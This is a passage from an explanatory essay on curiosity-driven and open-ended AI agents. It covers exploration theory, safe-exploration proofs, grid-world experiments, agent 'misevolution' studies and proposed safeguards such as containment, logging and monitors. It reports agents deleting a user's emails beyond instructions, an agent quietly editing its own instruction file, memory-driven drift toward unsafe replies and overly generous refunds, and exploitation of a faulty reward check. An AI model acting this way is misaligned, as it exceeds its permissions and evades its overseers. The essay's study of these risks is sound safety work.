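| The agent finds an unforeseen technique | Eko's throw in mid-jump | A close reading of the simulator's code, or a long trial |
| Combined rewards have a side effect | Motif's hallucinated Oracle | Training on the combined reward, not on each part |
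| The agent pursues noise or trivia | A surprisal-seeking agent at a noisy television | Working through the reward formula, or testing with noise |

Even when runs vary, a designer can often predict how frequently an outcome will occur. Eight of Eko's 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, so a designer could expect roughly 60% of new agents to do so, without knowing which ones. The agent at the television is even easier to predict, since anyone who has worked out what its reward encourages knows where it will end up. However, more runs of the same experiment would have helped predict the unforeseen throw only if someone had read the transcripts.

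Side effects can also last longer than designers intend. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and that in a noisy environment some of these rewards may not fade as the agent gains experience. Designers can reduce the weight on the intrinsic reward over time, but this does not undo habits the agent has already learned.

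### When novelty is the aim

For some researchers, a system that stopped surprising people would have failed. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system as one whose output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, proofs or an agent's successive policies. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The two conditions are

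$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{novelty:}\quad & \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \\
\text{learnability:}\quad & \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]
\end{aligned}
$$

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at some point, there will always be a later artifact that is less predictable. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions of later artifacts.

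For example, $\ell(t,T) = T - t$ meets both conditions. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an error of 10 for artifact 20 and 90 for artifact 100. After 90 artifacts, the observer's error for artifact 100 falls to 10. The error for predictions made ten artifacts ahead is always 10, but if the observer stops revising its predictions, the error grows without limit for later artifacts.

The definition excludes a noisy television. An observer soon learns the statistics of static, so the static stops being novel. If someone keeps switching to random channels, the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

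Whether a system is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable, depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student could, and an alien expert might find nothing new in them. Successive versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, were open-ended for human observers because they made moves that experts thought unlikely, and people played better after studying those moves. AdA, an agent trained on billions of variations of simulated 3D tasks, was open-ended for about a month of training before its new abilities began to level off. According to Hughes and colleagues, an ordinary foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset.

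Some researchers accept that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) go further in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, arguing that this unpredictability makes harm inherently hard to anticipate. A system for scientific discovery might produce many harmless results and then one that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a safety check on the earlier results would not cover the later one.

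The definition supports part of this argument. It implies that a single safety check before deployment will become outdated, but not that people who keep watching will be surprised. An unpredictable artifact also doesn't have to be dangerous. Observers may be unable to guess a theorem-proving system's next theorem, but they can predict that it will be text on an isolated computer. The novelty condition leaves open whether observers can predict the features that bear on harm, which is what matters for safety.

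Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives observers some basis for predicting behaviour. That basis can be weak, since Motif's designers did not foresee the hallucinated Oracle even though their agents had a fixed reward.

### An explorer that tries everything

Exploration can be dangerous even when the agent's reward is exactly what its designers wanted. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual success in any environment will meet any trap that stays within its reach.

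They consider an agent that lives one continuous life, without restarts. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate,

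$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

So the agent must eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is in. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap where every action earns no reward already meets it.

The two-step proof assumes that, in the true environment, the agent can't reach a state where it receives near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven".

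Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions $n$ times and never again. In a second environment, identical except that the next try would bring maximal reward permanently, the agent would have the same experience and so behave the same way. It would never get the maximal reward, which breaks the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every computable sequence of actions in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

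One of these sequences may destroy the agent. If the opportunity keeps returning and each try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a similar result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

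Exploring for information gain does not protect an agent from the outcome the theorem describes. Inq explores when it expects to gain information, but it meets the strong guarantee, so the theorem applies to it in full.

The theorem shows that a designer cannot build an agent that is certain to master any environment and also certain to explore it safely. It does not predict that the language-model agents in the earlier sections will destroy themselves, because none of them is guaranteed to master every environment.

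### Giving up the guarantee, or asking for help

An agent can escape by accepting that it may miss something. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, stops exploring once it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 fails, trying again has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent keeps to the safe action.

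An agent can also let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to gain more information. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, including Inq, while handing over control in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still enter a trap if it predicts wrongly while acting alone.

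Later work clarifies when asking for help is enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an algorithm must either consult its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. Avoiding both requires a mentor whose behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that an agent can also earn high reward. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, on the assumption that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, even if the number of states is infinite and some mistakes are permanent.

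The proof guarantees only slow learning, especially when states have many dimensions. The bound on the total shortfall grows with time $T$ roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To halve the bound on the average shortfall, an agent must run for 16 times as long when $n = 1$ and about four million times as long when $n = 10$. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but the proof does not show that they will.

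When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), abstaining gives a reward of zero, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The proposed algorithm experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to explore.

### Curiosity and control beside lava

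A small experiment in *From Curiosity to Competence*, by Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, shows that the choice of intrinsic reward affects how much danger an agent faces. The experiment used a grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent started in a corner behind a narrow gap bordered by lava. It could reach a larger area by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route. The experiment compared agents that sought novelty, information gain, empowerment (control over what happens next), or the sum or product of information gain and empowerment.

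The simplest agents kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain explored most thoroughly but died many times, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed at its starting point and never died. The agent that sought the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there. It discovered more states per death than agents that sought either reward alone.

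So combining rewards can make behaviour safer, as well as cause side effects like the one in Motif. Someone who had seen only the reckless agent and the motionless one might not have guessed how an agent with both rewards would behave.

The next experiments used DreamerV3 agents, which learn their own representation of the world from images, and combining the rewards helped less. The novelty agent did surprisingly little, because small changes in its representation kept making familiar places look new. The information-gain agent fixated on randomly moving walls in some tests. Its reward compared its guesses about the current state before and after seeing the image, so each random movement counted as information even if the agent had nothing left to learn about the rules.

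When an agent died in these worlds, the episode ended and the agent started again. The experiment therefore shows how often curiosity leads an agent into danger it can learn from, but not how an agent would fare with only one life. The experiment also did not use a pretrained model. A language model that already associated lava with death might have avoided the edge from the start, or might have used its general knowledge to try riskier routes.

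### Does a pretrained model narrow behaviour or widen it?

Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models steer exploration toward things people find relevant. If so, that exploration should also be easier for people to predict. OMNI's agents almost never practised tasks that GPT-3 labelled boring, so a person who knew the game could have guessed most of their curriculum. Nearly all of Eko's agents built, climbed, drew patterns and experimented, as one might expect a person on an island to do.

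A pretrained model can also make an agent more capable, which gives it more ways to act. Motif's agents, for example, survived long enough to exploit the faulty Oracle check. Some of Eko's early agents read the island's source code, which an agent starting from random weights would never have tried. On this view, curiosity drives an agent to try unusual things, and the pretrained model makes it able to do more of them.

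The pairing can make behaviour both easier and harder to predict. Eko's agents kept to familiar themes, but within those themes they found a throwing technique their designers didn't know about. An experiment would have to measure themes and techniques separately.

An experiment could use four groups of agents in the same environment, one with a curiosity reward, one with pretraining, one with both and one with neither. Before the runs, people who know the environment would predict what each group will try and which methods it will use. They would revise their predictions after watching some of the runs, which would give a practical version of the error $\ell(t,T)$. The researchers would need many runs per group and would have to compare agents at equal levels of success, because more skilful agents do more of everything.

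Predictions should be more accurate for both pretrained groups if pretraining narrows behaviour. If combining pretraining with curiosity widens behaviour, the group with both should use more unforeseen methods than the sum of their separate effects would suggest. A second environment could make familiar associations misleading, for example with keys that do nothing and floor tiles that open doors. Agents that relied on a human sense of what matters would then predictably explore the wrong objects. None of the studies in the earlier sections made this comparison.

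### Surprises without a curiosity reward

Agents already in use behave unexpectedly for reasons unrelated to curiosity. Sheth and colleagues cite an incident with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's accounts. A user had told the agent to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own SOUL.md, the kind of file that described Eko's character. No one noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

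Controlled experiments point to similar causes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change as they work by retraining themselves, saving memories, making tools or reorganising their own workflow. They call harmful drift from these changes "misevolution". The table shows some of their results in percent, including how much a simple added instruction helped. For memories, they instructed agents to treat them as references and decide independently.

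| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies saved in memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Coding strategies saved in memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Past client cases placed in memory | Unsafe replies, average across models | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow optimised for coding scores | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

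The researchers wrote the 40 client case histories themselves, so the figures show that agents are vulnerable but don't measure how often they go wrong in practice. In a separate simulation of customer service, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and soon began offering refunds too freely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which agents save highly rated interactions and retrieve them when a new case looks similar.

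Eko also relied on saved notes, and a false note kept one of its agents on the ground for thirty hours. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with assigned tasks and a memory could get stuck in much the same way, so free exploration may not be to blame.

Of the training methods tested, the closest to curiosity is Absolute Zero, in which a model proposes coding tasks that it can learn from and then solves them. Models trained this way became less safe, even though their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. But a model trained on planning tasks and an agent that practised using a computer also became less safe. To show that self-chosen tasks were the cause, researchers would need to train another copy of the model for just as long on coding tasks chosen by people.

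### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have proposed running exploring agents in contained environments, recording everything they do, having people review the agents' goals, and limiting how far they can explore. The evidence for these measures varies widely.

Cloos and colleagues showed that containment can work by isolating Eko's agents from the internet and from one another, after which nothing on the island could affect anything outside it. However, containment does not show how the same agents would behave with access to something valuable, and it works only as long as the barrier holds.

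Sheth and colleagues argue that the behaviour of open-ended systems is hard to trace, because small differences build up and nobody can recreate the exact conditions. Recording runs helps. The software behind Eko's island saves the state of the world, the agent's transcript and its files, and it can pause and resume a run. The researchers used that record to follow the discovery of the throw step by step. They could also restart several copies from the same saved moment to see where their histories diverge. Shao and colleagues used logs to find the refund that changed their agent's behaviour. But people can use a recording to explain a problem only once they look at it, as the two-week delay with OpenClaw shows.

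Less direct evidence supports human review of goals. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people could steer an open-ended system as it runs. Sheth and colleagues propose lightweight automatic monitors that pass doubtful cases to more careful reviewers, since people can't check everything. The formal results on mentors support a slightly different arrangement, in which a person shows the agent what to do. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may also fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. Approving a goal could therefore be less safe than demonstrating how to pursue it.

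Warnings in the prompt can help too. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. When the prompt told the agent to assess each project's safety first, one Qwen3 model's refusal rate rose from 7% to 69%. The model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless ones it would also have refused.

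Limited exploration has the strongest evidence. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use uncertainty as an intrinsic reward, but only within a set of policies that the agent has good reason to think are safe. The agent keeps every model of its world that still fits the data, $\mathcal{M}_n$, and calculates the worst expected cost of a policy under any of them:

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f)$$

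The cost $J_c$ might count collisions. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ already in the set:

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

Here $d$ is the highest acceptable cost and $D$ is an upper bound on the extra cost that the difference between the two policies could cause. Suppose $d = 10$ and the known policy has a worst-case cost of 6. A new policy with $D = 3$ is allowed, but one with $D = 5$ is not. If more data reduces the known policy's worst-case cost to 4, the second policy is allowed too. Curiosity makes the agent safer in a sense, because the data it gathers lets it rule out more bad possibilities.

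For an idealised version, As and colleagues proved that the agent stays within the limit throughout learning, with high probability, and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. A practical version that learns from images did well on hard exploration tasks and broke the limits much less often than earlier methods. This seems to conflict with Sheth and colleagues' claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which gains in two must reduce the third. The trade-off may apply to a method that is already as good as possible, but existing methods can evidently still improve on more than one of the three.

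The proof avoids the trap theorem by assuming much more about the world. Small changes must have limited effects, the agent must know what counts as a cost, and it must start with at least one safe policy. As and colleagues suggest getting that policy from a simulator or from demonstrations. A pretrained model could also propose one, but the guarantee would depend on the model being right about what is dangerous.
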